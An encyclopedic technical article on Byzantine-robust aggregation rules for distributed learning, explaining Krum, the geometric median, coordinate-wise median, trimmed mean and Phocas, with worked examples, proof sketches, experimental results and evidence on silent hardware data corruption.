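# Phocas, FABA and related aggregation rules for distributed learning with Byzantine workers

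## Distributed training with faulty workers and the defences known by 2017

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. In distributed training, machines called workers each compute a correction to the model from their own share of the data, and a central server combines these corrections and applies the result. Ordinary systems average the corrections, so a single wrong one can ruin the average. A robust aggregation rule instead keeps the result close to what the honest workers alone would have produced.

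Between 2018 and 2020 researchers proposed two families of such rules that need little computation. The coordinate-wise rules, which include the trimmed mean and Phocas, work on each number in the correction separately. FABA and VBOR discard whole corrections that lie far from the average. Researchers developed both families in response to the geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum, defences that existed by the end of 2017.

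### How the server and the workers train a model

A model's d parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, form a point x in d-dimensional space. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model does on the data. Its gradient ∇Q(x) is a d-dimensional vector that points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so training moves x the opposite way. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch.

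With a server and n workers, training runs in synchronous rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Worker i draws a mini-batch, computes its gradient estimate vᵢ and sends it back. Once the server has all n vectors, it updates the model:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(v₁, …, vₙ)

Here γₜ is the learning rate and F is the aggregation rule, which in ordinary training is the average. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n the variance of a single estimate, which is much of the reason for using n workers.

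### One worker controls the average

Machines in a distributed system can crash, leave some requests unanswered, or answer too early or too late. Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, classify Byzantine faults as the most general kind, in which a machine may do anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, list software bugs, network delays, biased local data and deliberate attacks among the causes. A worker that attacks in every round is harder to handle than occasional memory errors. Xia, Tao and Li (2020), in *Defenses against Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Deep Neural Networks*, estimate that memory errors that flip bits occur about once every several months, and argue that training can recover from them as it would from a new random starting point.

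A Byzantine worker that knows the sum of the other n − 1 vectors can make the average equal any vector r by sending n·r minus that sum. When the server averages all n vectors, the others cancel and the result is r.

Suppose four honest workers send (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (4, 4). Their sum is (8, 8) and their mean is (2, 2). A fifth worker can turn the average of all five into (−2, −2), the exact opposite, by sending 5·(−2, −2) − (8, 8) = (−18, −18). The server then moves up the cost function instead of down, by a step of the same length. To stall training instead, the attacker can send (−8, −8), which makes the sum zero and leaves the model unchanged. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show how little it takes to disrupt training.

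Weighting the workers differently does not help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced Krum, proved that one Byzantine worker can set any linear combination of the vectors with non-zero weights to any value it likes, by adjusting what it sends to account for the weights. Averaging a random subset also fails if the attacker can predict the random choice, according to *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017).

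### Why the defence sits in the aggregation rule

The classical remedy in distributed computing is replication, in which several machines do the same job and the system accepts the majority answer. For SGD, this removes the benefit of using many workers, because n machines processing the same mini-batch do only the work of one. If the workers instead process different mini-batches and vote on an update, they cannot tell whether a worker computed it from real data.

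Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, designed a scheme that replicates each gradient computation on only some of the workers and still recovers the correct sum of gradients exactly, so the trained model is identical to one trained without attackers. They also proved that any scheme with exact recovery must compute each gradient at least 2f + 1 times on average to withstand f Byzantine workers. Withstanding one attacker therefore requires at least three times as much gradient computation, and withstanding nine attackers among 32 workers requires at least 19 times as much.

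The server could instead recompute some gradients itself as a spot check. Xia, Tao and Li point out that an attacker who knows a fixed timetable of checks can evade them by behaving well at the right moments, while random checks require a lot of computation. The remaining option is to accept the n vectors as they come, compute each gradient once, and choose F so that a minority of false vectors cannot move the result far.

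### What the attacker may do and what the honest workers send

The classic threat model assumes that whole workers are corrupted. In each round, at most f of the n vectors are false, and the server receives the others exactly as honest workers computed them. A false vector may be wrong in all d coordinates, but the false values in every coordinate come from the same workers, at most f of them. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) later dropped this restriction.

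The server is trustworthy and knows f, or an upper bound on it, but not which workers are Byzantine. The Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the honest vectors, and they may collude. Chen and colleagues also let the set of Byzantine workers change from round to round, so records of earlier misbehaviour don't help the server.

The Krum analysis assumes that in each round the honest workers' vectors are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the true gradient g = ∇Q(xₜ). This holds when every worker samples uniformly from the same pool of data, but fails when, for example, each worker is a phone training on its own user's messages. The analysis relies heavily on this assumption, because if honest vectors cluster around g, a rule can find the gradient by finding the cluster. V denotes the variance of an honest gradient summed over all coordinates, which equals its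 expected squared distance from g.

### The geometric median

The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the received vectors. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of plain distances:

geometric median = the y that minimises ‖y − v₁‖ + … + ‖y − vₙ‖

Without the square, every vector pulls on the result with the same unit force, so only its direction matters, whereas with squared distances the pull grows in proportion to the vector's distance. In one dimension, dropping the square gives the ordinary median.

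Chen and colleagues state the resulting protection as a lemma. If a fraction α < 1/2 of the vectors are bad and the rest lie within distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within C·r of that point, where C = 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α). C is about 2.7 when one vector in five is bad and 6 when two in five are, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. Their own algorithm divides the n workers into k groups, averages within each group, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. It reduces to the plain average when k = 1 and to the plain geometric median when k = n. Since f attackers can corrupt at most f groups, k has to exceed 2f.

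### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum instead returns one of the received vectors. The obvious way to choose one, taking the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, fails when two attackers cooperate. Suppose five honest workers send the number 1, one attacker sends 595 and a second attacker sends 100. The first attacker's value pulls the average of all seven to 100, which is the value the second attacker sent. Since no point has a smaller sum of squared distances than the average, the rule selects the second attacker's value.

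One option is to check every subset of n − f vectors and keep the most compact one, but with 32 workers and nine attackers that means about 28 million subsets in every round. Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in Krum, which scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest other vectors and returns the vector with the lowest score. The scores of honest vectors exclude distances to remote vectors, so remote vectors can no longer shift the centre. In the seven-worker case, the honest vectors score 0 and the accomplice at 100 scores 29,403.

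For the five two-dimensional vectors above, n = 5 and f = 1, so each score covers two neighbours.

| Worker | Vector | Squared distances to the two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 13 and 13 | 26 |
| 5 (false) | (−18, −18) | 722 and 761 | 1,483 |

Krum returns (1, 1). Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so m = 1 gives Krum. The literature disagrees on how large m may be. The 2017 experiments used m = n − f, which here is 4. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved convergence for m up to n − f − 2, which here is 2, in *AGGREGATHOR* (2019), a system that runs Multi-Krum inside TensorFlow. Workers 2 and 3 tie for second place, and the tie goes to worker 2 because it has the lower number.

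| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (−2, −2) | 5.66 |
| Geometric median | (1.21, 1.21) | 1.12 |
| Krum | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 2 | (1.5, 1) | 1.12 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (2, 2) | 0 |

The geometric median takes this value because (4, 4) and (−18, −18) lie in exactly opposite directions from it, so their effects cancel. Moving the false vector out to (−1800, −1800) would not change the median. Multi-Krum with m = 4 recovers the honest mean because it drops one vector, and the false one is by far the most remote. A false vector closer to the honest ones would be harder to exclude.

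Definitions of Krum differ slightly, and the difference can change which vector it returns. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) counts the n − f nearest vectors, including the vector itself, which is one more neighbour than in the 2017 definition. In the example, every honest worker's score then includes its squared distance to (4, 4). The scores of the first three workers become 20, 16 and 16, and Krum returns (2, 1) instead of (1, 1).

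### What the 2017 proof guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues first defined what a rule has to achieve. A rule is Byzantine resilient, in their sense, if its output F satisfies two conditions whatever the f false vectors are. The first is that F points, on average, roughly along the true gradient:

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin θ) · ‖g‖² > 0

The left side is the scalar product of the expected output with g, and θ is an angle below 90 degrees. (The property is usually called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where α is this angle, not the fraction f/n.) The second condition bounds the second, third and fourth moments of ‖F‖ in terms of the moments of an honest gradient, which rules out an output that is right on average but occasionally enormous.

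Krum meets both conditions if 2f + 2 < n and the honest gradients are accurate enough. The first requirement ensures that the winning vector has an honest neighbour. It has n − f − 2 neighbours, of which at most f are false, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and this number must be positive for the proof to work. The proof must also cover the case where a false vector wins, in which case its score is no higher than any honest vector's. An honest vector has f + 1 non-neighbours, at least one of them honest, so its false neighbours are no farther from it than that honest non-neighbour. Distances between honest vectors therefore limit how far the winner can be from the honest vectors.

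The accuracy requirement is η·√V < ‖g‖, with

η² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

and sin θ equals η·√V/‖g‖. This is demanding. For five workers with one attacker η is about 4.2; for 32 workers with nine attackers it is about 19, so the noise √V may be at most a nineteenth of the gradient's length. The four honest vectors of the example, taken as a sample, suggest a √V of about 2 where the theorem would allow 0.67. Krum did fine there, but without any guarantee. Larger mini-batches help slowly, since nine times the data cuts √V to a third.

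Resilience implies convergence under standard conditions on the cost function and the learning rate, but only while the accuracy requirement holds. Near a minimum, g shrinks but the noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore take their theorem to mean that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η·√V. Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice.

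Multi-Krum had weaker theoretical support in 2017. The preprint sketched a proof for a version that runs Krum repeatedly and removes the winner each time, provided that n − m > 2f + 2. This condition cannot hold when one of five workers is an attacker. The preprint did not settle whether the guarantee also holds for the version used today, which computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the best scores.

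### Two complaints about Krum

Krum bases each step on one worker's mini-batch and discards the other workers' results, however many workers are honest. Xia, Tao and colleagues argue in *FABA* (2019) that this brings almost no improvement over training on a single machine. In their test with 32 workers, nine of them Byzantine, each mini-batch held four examples, so Krum learned from four examples per step although the 23 honest workers had processed 92. A reviewer of the Krum paper had already noted, in NIPS's published reviews (*Machine Learning with Adversaries*, 2017), that Krum lagged far behind plain averaging when there were no Byzantine workers and showed its strength only once a third of the workers were Byzantine. Multi-Krum recovers much of the loss by averaging m gradients. According to *Supplementary proofs : AGGREGATHOR*, its speed relative to plain averaging when nobody attacks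 is √(m/n), which for n = 32 workers is 0.18 at m = 1 and 0.81 at m = 21.

Multi-Krum does not address the second complaint, that comparing every pair of vectors takes a lot of computation. With 32 workers, the server must compute 496 distances in every round, each over all d parameters, which number in the billions for a large model. The number of pairs grows with the square of n, whereas averaging requires only one pass over the vectors. The geometric median needs no pairwise distances, but it has no closed formula, so the server must approximate it iteratively. Chen and colleagues warn that on large data this can take far longer than computing the gradients.

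## Early 2018: corruption of single coordinates and the median rules

Krum and the geometric median treat each worker's vector as one point, so a single corrupted coordinate makes the whole vector bad. This does no harm as long as most vectors have no corrupted coordinates. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta considered faults that corrupt individual coordinates, for instance on a wire or in a network interface, and that may leave no worker's vector intact.

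### One row per worker, one column per coordinate

In each round the server receives n·d numbers, which fit in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each coordinate. Whole-worker corruption makes up to f rows false. Coordinate corruption allows up to f false values in each column, in any rows. Here is one case of each for five workers, five coordinates and f = 1, with × for a false value:

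| Worker | Whole-worker corruption | Coordinate corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | × ○ ○ ○ ○ |
| 2 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ × ○ ○ ○ |
| 3 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ × ○ ○ |
| 4 | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ × ○ |
| 5 | × × × × × | ○ ○ ○ ○ × |

Both patterns contain five false values, one per column, but whole-worker corruption leaves four vectors intact while coordinate corruption leaves none. Whole-worker corruption is the special case of coordinate corruption in which the f false values in every column fall in the same f rows. Any guarantee that holds under coordinate corruption therefore also holds under whole-worker corruption, but the reverse need not be true.

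Dimensional Byzantine resilience is the guarantee for corruption of single coordinates. It requires the two conditions from the Krum analysis, on the output's average direction and on its moments, to hold for any false values, with up to f of them in each coordinate.

### Why returning a received vector fails

No rule that returns one of the received vectors can meet this standard. The proof uses the diagonal pattern in the table. Suppose that there are at least as many coordinates as workers and that g is non-zero in the first n of them. For every i, the attacker replaces coordinate i of vector i with a huge number whose sign is opposite to that of g in that coordinate. Each column then holds at most one false value, so even f = 1 permits the pattern. If the rule returns vector k, the scalar product of that vector with g includes the huge number times coordinate k of g. This term is negative,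 and the attacker can make it large enough to outweigh all the others. The output therefore points against the gradient whichever vector the rule returns.

Krum and the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest summed distance to the others, both fail as a direct consequence. The theorem does not cover rules that average several received vectors, but the same pattern defeats them. Multi-Krum's average contains m of the huge numbers, each divided only by m, and an attacker can offset the division by sending larger numbers. FABA, which averages the vectors left after it removes the farthest, fails for the same reason.

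### The geometric median: a proof for whole workers only

The geometric median need not coincide with any received vector, so the theorem does not cover it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proved that it withstands whole-worker corruption for any f below n/2, provided that

C·√(n − f)·√V < ‖g‖, with C = (2n − 2f)/(n − 2f)

C is the constant from the lemma of Chen, Su and Xu. The new proof applies that lemma with r set to the largest distance between g and any honest vector. It bounds r² by the sum of the squared distances from g to all the honest vectors, which has expected value (n − f)V. They stated that the geometric median fails under coordinate corruption, and their experiments supported this, but they did not prove it.

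The geometric median fails in a small example with five workers. Each worker computes the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) exactly, and faults then change coordinate i of worker i's vector to −100. The geometric median must have the same value in all five coordinates, because renumbering the workers and the coordinates together leaves the set of vectors unchanged. Every point of this form is equally far from all five vectors, so the one with the smallest sum of distances also has the smallest sum of squared distances. That point is the average, −19.2 in every coordinate.

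*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) measures robustness by the smallest fraction of false values per column that can push an estimate arbitrarily far away. For n points in d dimensions, this fraction is at most ⌈n/d⌉/n for any estimator that rotates along with the data. The geometric median is such an estimator because it depends only on distances, so one false value per column is enough once d reaches n. The proof of the bound changes one value in each row to move all n points onto a distant hyperplane, and the estimate must move with them.

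### Coordinate-wise median and mean around median

To withstand corruption of single coordinates, a rule has to treat the columns separately. The coordinate-wise median, which the paper calls the marginal median, takes the median of the n values in each column. Mean around median averages the n − f values nearest the median in each column, including the median itself.

In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, both columns contain the honest values 1, 1, 2 and 4 and the false value −18. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (1, 1), the same as Krum's output. In each column, mean around median drops −18, the value farthest from 1, and averages the other four, which gives the honest mean (2, 2).

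With the diagonal faults in five dimensions, the rules separate completely:

| Rule | Output when the true gradient is 1 in every coordinate |
|---|---|
| Average | −19.2 in every coordinate |
| Geometric median | −19.2 in every coordinate |
| Krum | (−100, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | −24.25 in four coordinates, 1 in the fifth |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 in every coordinate |
| Mean around median | 1 in every coordinate |

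Working column by column also suits large systems, which often divide the parameters among several servers. Each server can compute these two rules on its own columns, but the servers have to communicate to compute Krum or the geometric median, which need distances between whole vectors.

### The conditions, and the d that remains in them

The proof for the coordinate-wise median uses the fact that if most values in a column are honest, the median lies between the smallest and the largest honest value. To see this for odd n, suppose the median itself is false. Only (n − 1)/2 places lie on either side of it, and at least (n + 1)/2 values are honest, so there are honest values on both sides. The median's squared error in each column is therefore at most the largest squared error of an honest value. As with the geometric median, the proof bounds this maximum by the sum of the squared errors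 of all n − f honest values. Adding up the columns gives an expected squared error of at most (n − f)V.

Write σ² for the variance of an honest gradient per coordinate, averaged over the coordinates, so that √V = √d·σ. Both rules are dimensionally resilient for f below n/2 under these conditions:

- coordinate-wise median: √(n − f) · √d·σ < ‖g‖
- mean around median: √(10(n − f)) · √d·σ < ‖g‖

The factor 10 arises because the proof splits the error of mean around median into the rule's distance from the median and the median's own error, and each split introduces a factor of 2. The next table gives the coefficient of √V in each rule's condition. A lower coefficient means the theorem allows more noise.

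| Rule | n = 5, f = 1 | n = 32, f = 9 | Corruption covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 4.2 | 19.4 | whole-worker |
| Geometric median | 5.3 | 15.8 | whole-worker |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2.0 | 4.8 | coordinate |
| Mean around median | 6.3 | 15.2 | coordinate |

These numbers are a poor guide to performance. They grow with the number of honest workers, although more honest values generally make a median steadier. Mean around median also looks much worse than the coordinate-wise median by these numbers, but it performed better in most of the experiments.

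The word "dimensional" describes where the faults may fall. The guarantee still depends on the dimension d, which appears in both conditions. A network with 118,000 parameters has √d of about 344. If the noise per coordinate is 0.001, then √V is 0.34, and with 20 workers and f = 8 the condition for the coordinate-wise median requires a gradient norm above about 1.2. The gradient norm can also grow with the number of parameters, so the condition in effect compares the typical size of a gradient coordinate with the typical noise in it. Coordinates that contribute noise but hardly any gradient make the condition harder to satisfy.

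Some dependence on d is unavoidable under coordinate corruption. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2020) proves that for Gaussian data every rule has a worst-case error of at least order α√d, in units of the noise. Under whole-worker corruption, the best achievable error is of order α regardless of d. The coordinate-wise median is close to the best possible under coordinate corruption when the coordinates are uncorrelated, α is well below one half and there are many workers. Each coordinate then has an error of order α, and d such errors combine to α√d.

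### The gambler fault

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta designed one fault to show the difference between the two models. Twenty servers each hold a twentieth of the parameters. The attacker, who knows nothing about the gradients, picks one server and multiplies each number arriving there by −10²⁰ with probability 0.0005. They called this attacker the gambler because it relies on chance to break a rule's assumptions in some round.

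Suppose that the server holds 50,000 parameters and there are 20 workers. It receives a million numbers per round, of which about 500 become false, or 25 per worker. The probability that one worker's share escapes entirely is

(1 − 0.0005)^50,000 ≈ e⁻²⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹

so in practice every vector is false. Each column, by contrast, contains only 0.01 false values on average. The chance that a given column has nine or more is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, and the chance that any of the 50,000 columns does is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰. Nine is the number that matters for mean around median with f set to 8, as in the experiments. The coordinate-wise median withstands nine false values out of 20 and needs ten to break, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³ per round.

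The MNIST experiment used a smaller network. Its layer sizes imply 118,282 parameters, or about 5,900 per server, so a worker's share stays clean about 5% of the time. In roughly a third of the 500 training rounds, no worker's share is clean, and Krum has to return a vector with at least one number multiplied by −10²⁰, which can destroy the model in a single round.

The calculation depends on the faults being random. An attacker who could choose where to put those 500 false values could place ten in one column and control that coordinate. Liu and colleagues also analysed an attacker limited by the total number of values it can corrupt in the table, rather than the number in each column. If that limit is at least 1/d of all values, the attacker can replace an entire column, and no rule can recover that coordinate unless other coordinates contain the same information.

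### What the experiments found

The experiments used 20 workers and two image-recognition tasks. For handwritten digits (MNIST), the workers trained a network with two hidden layers for 500 rounds on mini-batches of 32. For small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), they trained a convolutional network for 4,000 rounds on mini-batches of 128. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In the Gaussian fault, six workers send random noise with a standard deviation of 200. In the omniscient fault, six workers send the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The bit-flip fault alters one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates by flipping its 22nd, 30th, 31st and 32nd bits. These bits, counted from the least significant end, include the sign and the two highest exponent bits, so a small gradient value changes sign and becomes about 2⁶⁴ times as large.

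| Fault | Krum | Multi-Krum | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median | Mean around median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | slowest | like averaging | like averaging | slightly slower | like averaging |
| Gaussian | slowest | slightly slower | unaffected | slightly slower | unaffected |
| Omniscient | slower, same final accuracy | slightly behind | bad solution | bad solution | unaffected |
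| Bit-flip | fails | fails | fails | works | works |
| Gambler | fails | fails | fails | works | works |

Plain averaging failed under every fault. Results on the photographs were similar to those on the digits. Changing the value of f given to Krum and Multi-Krum did not stop them from failing under the bit-flip fault. A few months later, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) reported in *Phocas* that the trimmed mean and Phocas also survived this fault.

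The coordinate-wise median fails under the omniscient fault even though six false vectors out of 20 are well within its limit. In a column where the honest sum is positive, the six false values all lie far below the 14 honest ones. The median of the 20 values then falls between the fourth- and fifth-lowest honest values, which for bell-shaped noise is a little over half a standard deviation below the honest mean. If the true gradient in that coordinate is smaller than this shift, the update tends to go the wrong way. By the lemma, the median still lies within the honest range, but the noise condition no longer holds. Mean around median avoids this failure because it uses f to decide how many values to remove, and the six it removes are the false ones, which are by far the most remote.

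Mean around median can also fail if f is set too low. It crashed under the gambler fault with f set to 2. At that setting it averages the 18 values nearest the median, so it cannot exclude three false values in one column. At the gambler's rate, a column should contain that many in about one round in 1,200, or in roughly a third of runs of 500 rounds. The coordinate-wise median needs no estimate of f, and under this fault it did slightly better than mean around median, even when the latter used f = 8. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta recommended the coordinate-wise median for most applications because they considered the omniscient fault hard to carry out in practice.

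### The same idea in statistics

Statisticians had already met this problem in ordinary data tables, where they call a single false entry a cellwise outlier. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues, 2009) presents a formal model in which each entry is false independently with probability ε. A row with d entries then has no false entries with probability (1 − ε)^d. At ε = 5%, more than half of all rows contain a false entry once d reaches 14. Hubert and colleagues recall that speakers at seminars in Zürich presented this formula as an open problem in the early 1980s. The gambler fault is the same model with ε = 0.05%, applied to the columns on one server.

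Alqallaf and colleagues tested it on 100 observations with 15 variables, adding errors to 15% of the entries in each column, so that over 90% of rows contained at least one error. As the errors grew, three established robust estimators broke down, while the coordinate-wise median barely changed. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2023) also describes this median as the typical way to estimate a centre reliably from such data.

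The statistical work also identified the main weakness of coordinate-wise rules, which is that they cannot detect a row whose entries are each ordinary but whose combination is not. If the two coordinates of honest vectors are always nearly equal, then (1, 4) is suspicious even when 1 and 4 are both common values. Alqallaf and colleagues concluded that no single method protects fully against both kinds of outlier in high dimensions. The defender can also use relations between coordinates to repair false values before averaging. Liu and colleagues did this for missing values and, on several real data sets, got a smaller error than the coordinate-wise median. But repairing values that an attacker has replaced is computationally intractable in general.

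### Does real hardware fail this way?

Evidence on hardware faults is much better now than it was in 2018. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong result without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two published rates for large language models. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini. The six interruptions were 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected GPU interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

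Xie, Koyejo and Gupta modelled these faults as numbers damaged on the way to the server, but most arise elsewhere, because data-centre networks protect their traffic with parity checks or error-correcting codes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the common codes correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three or more can go undetected, and that the codes do not cover unprotected links or errors made during computation.

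An error during computation usually looks more like whole-worker corruption. A wrong intermediate value can spread through later matrix multiplications to many coordinates of that worker's gradient, while the other workers remain correct. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks and on healthy ones. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of attention computation were wrong, yet its gradient never differed from the correct one by more than 5.1% of the gradient's length. Averaging over many workers would dilute such an error further. The damage was still occasionally severe. When they fine-tuned a model on a question-answering task, the loss on one machine spiked near the end and the final model had zero accuracy.

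Hardware faults can also produce numbers as extreme as the gambler's. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside the matrix multiplications of language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. During the gradient computation, these flips increased the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. The researchers injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment shows how bad a fault can be but not how frequent. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the errors tend to be so large because small numbers have mostly zeros in the high bits of their exponents, and turning one of those zeros into a one multiplies the number enormously.

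Coordinate corruption is therefore an unconvincing model of ordinary data-centre faults. It is more plausible for unprotected links and for an attacker who can tamper with traffic at one server. Engineers who deal with silent corruption have also tended to detect the fault and repeat the computation rather than change the averaging. To detect faults, TrainSDC compares how strongly each worker's layers amplify their input with the median of the other workers, and it reruns the step when one worker stands out. This and its other checks increased the running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

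## Spring 2018: the trimmed mean and Phocas

The coordinate-wise median relies on the middle of the values received for each coordinate. Under the omniscient fault, six Byzantine workers out of 20 shifted that middle far enough to ruin the model. The trimmed mean uses more of the values. For each coordinate, the server sorts the n received values, drops the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the remaining n − 2b. Setting b = 0 gives the plain average, and for odd n setting b = (n − 1)/2 gives the median.

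In March 2018, Yin, Chen and colleagues worked out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* how accurate a model trained with the trimmed mean can become. Later that spring, Xie and colleagues proved simpler bounds that also cover coordinate corruption, and proposed a second rule, Phocas, named after a Byzantine emperor. Phocas computes the trimmed mean of a coordinate and then averages the n − b values nearest to it, so it discards b values per coordinate instead of the 2b that the trimmed mean discards.

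### One coordinate worked through

Suppose four honest workers send 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one coordinate, so their mean is 2.5. A fifth worker sends a false value, and b = f = 1.

| False value | Trimmed mean averages | Trimmed mean | Phocas averages | Phocas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| −0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.525 |
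| 4.9 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 4.9 | 3.475 |

When the false value is −100, the trimmed mean drops it along with the honest value 4 at the other end, which pulls the result down to 2. Phocas then compares each value's distance from 2. Since 4 is only 2 away and −100 is 102 away, Phocas restores the 4 and recovers the mean of the honest values.

A false value of 0.1 is 1.9 away from the trimmed mean, slightly closer than the honest 4, so Phocas now keeps the false value and drops the honest one. Its error is 0.975, about twice the trimmed mean's 0.5. The plain average of all five values, 2.02, is closer to the honest mean than either rule's result.

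Phocas therefore undoes one-sided trimming when the outliers are far from the correct values, but can do worse than the trimmed mean when they are close to them. Its output jumps from 2.5 to 1.525 when the false value moves from −0.1 to 0.1. The trimmed mean changes without jumps and stays between 2 and 3 whatever the fifth worker sends, while an attacker can bring the output of Phocas arbitrarily close to 1.5 or 3.5.

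Mean around median gives the same outputs as Phocas in every row, because here the median and the trimmed mean coincide. Statisticians call mean around median the metrically trimmed mean. Kim (1992), in *The Metrically Trimmed Mean as a Robust Estimator of Location*, observed that it works well when the honest distribution is symmetric and the contamination is asymmetric, as in the first row.

### Why false values cannot move the two rules far

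The proof for the trimmed mean starts from the fact that adding f false values to n − f honest ones shifts any honest value by at most f places in the sorted list. The k-th smallest received value therefore lies between the (k − f)-th and the k-th smallest honest values. If it were larger than the k-th smallest honest value, at least k honest values would lie below it, but only k − 1 received values can. The same argument from the other end of the list gives the lower limit.

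Because this holds for every value that survives the trimming, the trimmed mean is at least the average of the n − b − f smallest honest values and at most the average of the n − b − f largest. In the example, n − b − f is 3, so the limits are 2 (the average of 1, 2 and 3) and 3 (the average of 2, 3 and 4).

Each limit is an average of all the honest values except b of them. What remains is to bound how far such an average can be from the true gradient. The errors of all n − f honest values partly cancel, so the expected square of their sum is only n − f times the variance of one value. The b missing values are the extreme ones, so the proof allows for no cancellation among them, and the expected square of their sum can be b times larger. Combining the two sums costs a factor of 2. After dividing by the square of the number of values and adding up the coordinates, Xie and colleagues obtain

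E‖trimmed mean − g‖² ≤ 2(b + 1)(n − f)/(n − b − f)² · V

The theorem's only stated condition is f < n/2, but the argument also requires b ≥ f. If b < f, the attackers can leave a huge value among those the server averages.

For Phocas, the proof compares distances from the trimmed mean. The honest values are among the received ones, so when the kept values and the honest values are each ranked by distance from the trimmed mean, each kept value is no farther away than the honest value of the same rank. Phocas keeps a false value only if it is at least as close as an honest value that it displaces. With the false value 0.1, the four kept values lie 0, 1, 1 and 1.9 from the trimmed mean, and the four honest values lie 0, 1, 1 and 2 from it.

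The squared distance from Phocas to the trimmed mean is thus at most the average squared distance from the honest values to the trimmed mean. That average depends on the spread of the honest values and on the trimmed mean's own error. The proof separates these contributions in two steps, each of which introduces a factor of 2, and arrives at 4V plus six times the trimmed mean's bound:

E‖Phocas − g‖² ≤ [4 + 12(b + 1)(n − f)/(n − b − f)²] · V

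### What the bounds are worth

The table gives the proved upper bounds on the expected squared error for 20 workers, as multiples of V. The figures for the two median rules follow from the earlier paper by the same researchers. On this scale, the expected squared error is 1 for a single honest gradient and 0.05 for the average of 20 honest gradients.

| Rule | b = f = 0 | b = f = 2 | b = f = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
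| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.42 | 3.06 |
| Phocas | 4.6 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Mean around median | 200 | 180 | 140 |
| Krum | 120 | 137 | 444 |

The Krum figures come from a bound that Xie and colleagues derived from the 2017 proof. Both of their own rules look far better than Krum, but Phocas, which they presented as an improvement on the trimmed mean, has a weaker guarantee, with a bound always more than six times as large as the trimmed mean's.

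Part of this is an artefact of the proof. At b = 0 both rules are the plain average, so both have an error of 0.05V. The trimmed mean's bound is twice this error, and Phocas's is 92 times it. The 4V term in Phocas's bound enters where the proof replaces the square of an average by the average of the squares. This step ignores the cancellation between errors, which is the reason for averaging. The bound therefore never falls below 4V, however many workers there are, and the theorem cannot show that Phocas with 20 workers beats one honest worker. The trimmed mean's bound can show that the trimmed mean beats one honest worker, but for large n only while fewer than about 21% of the workers are Byzantine.

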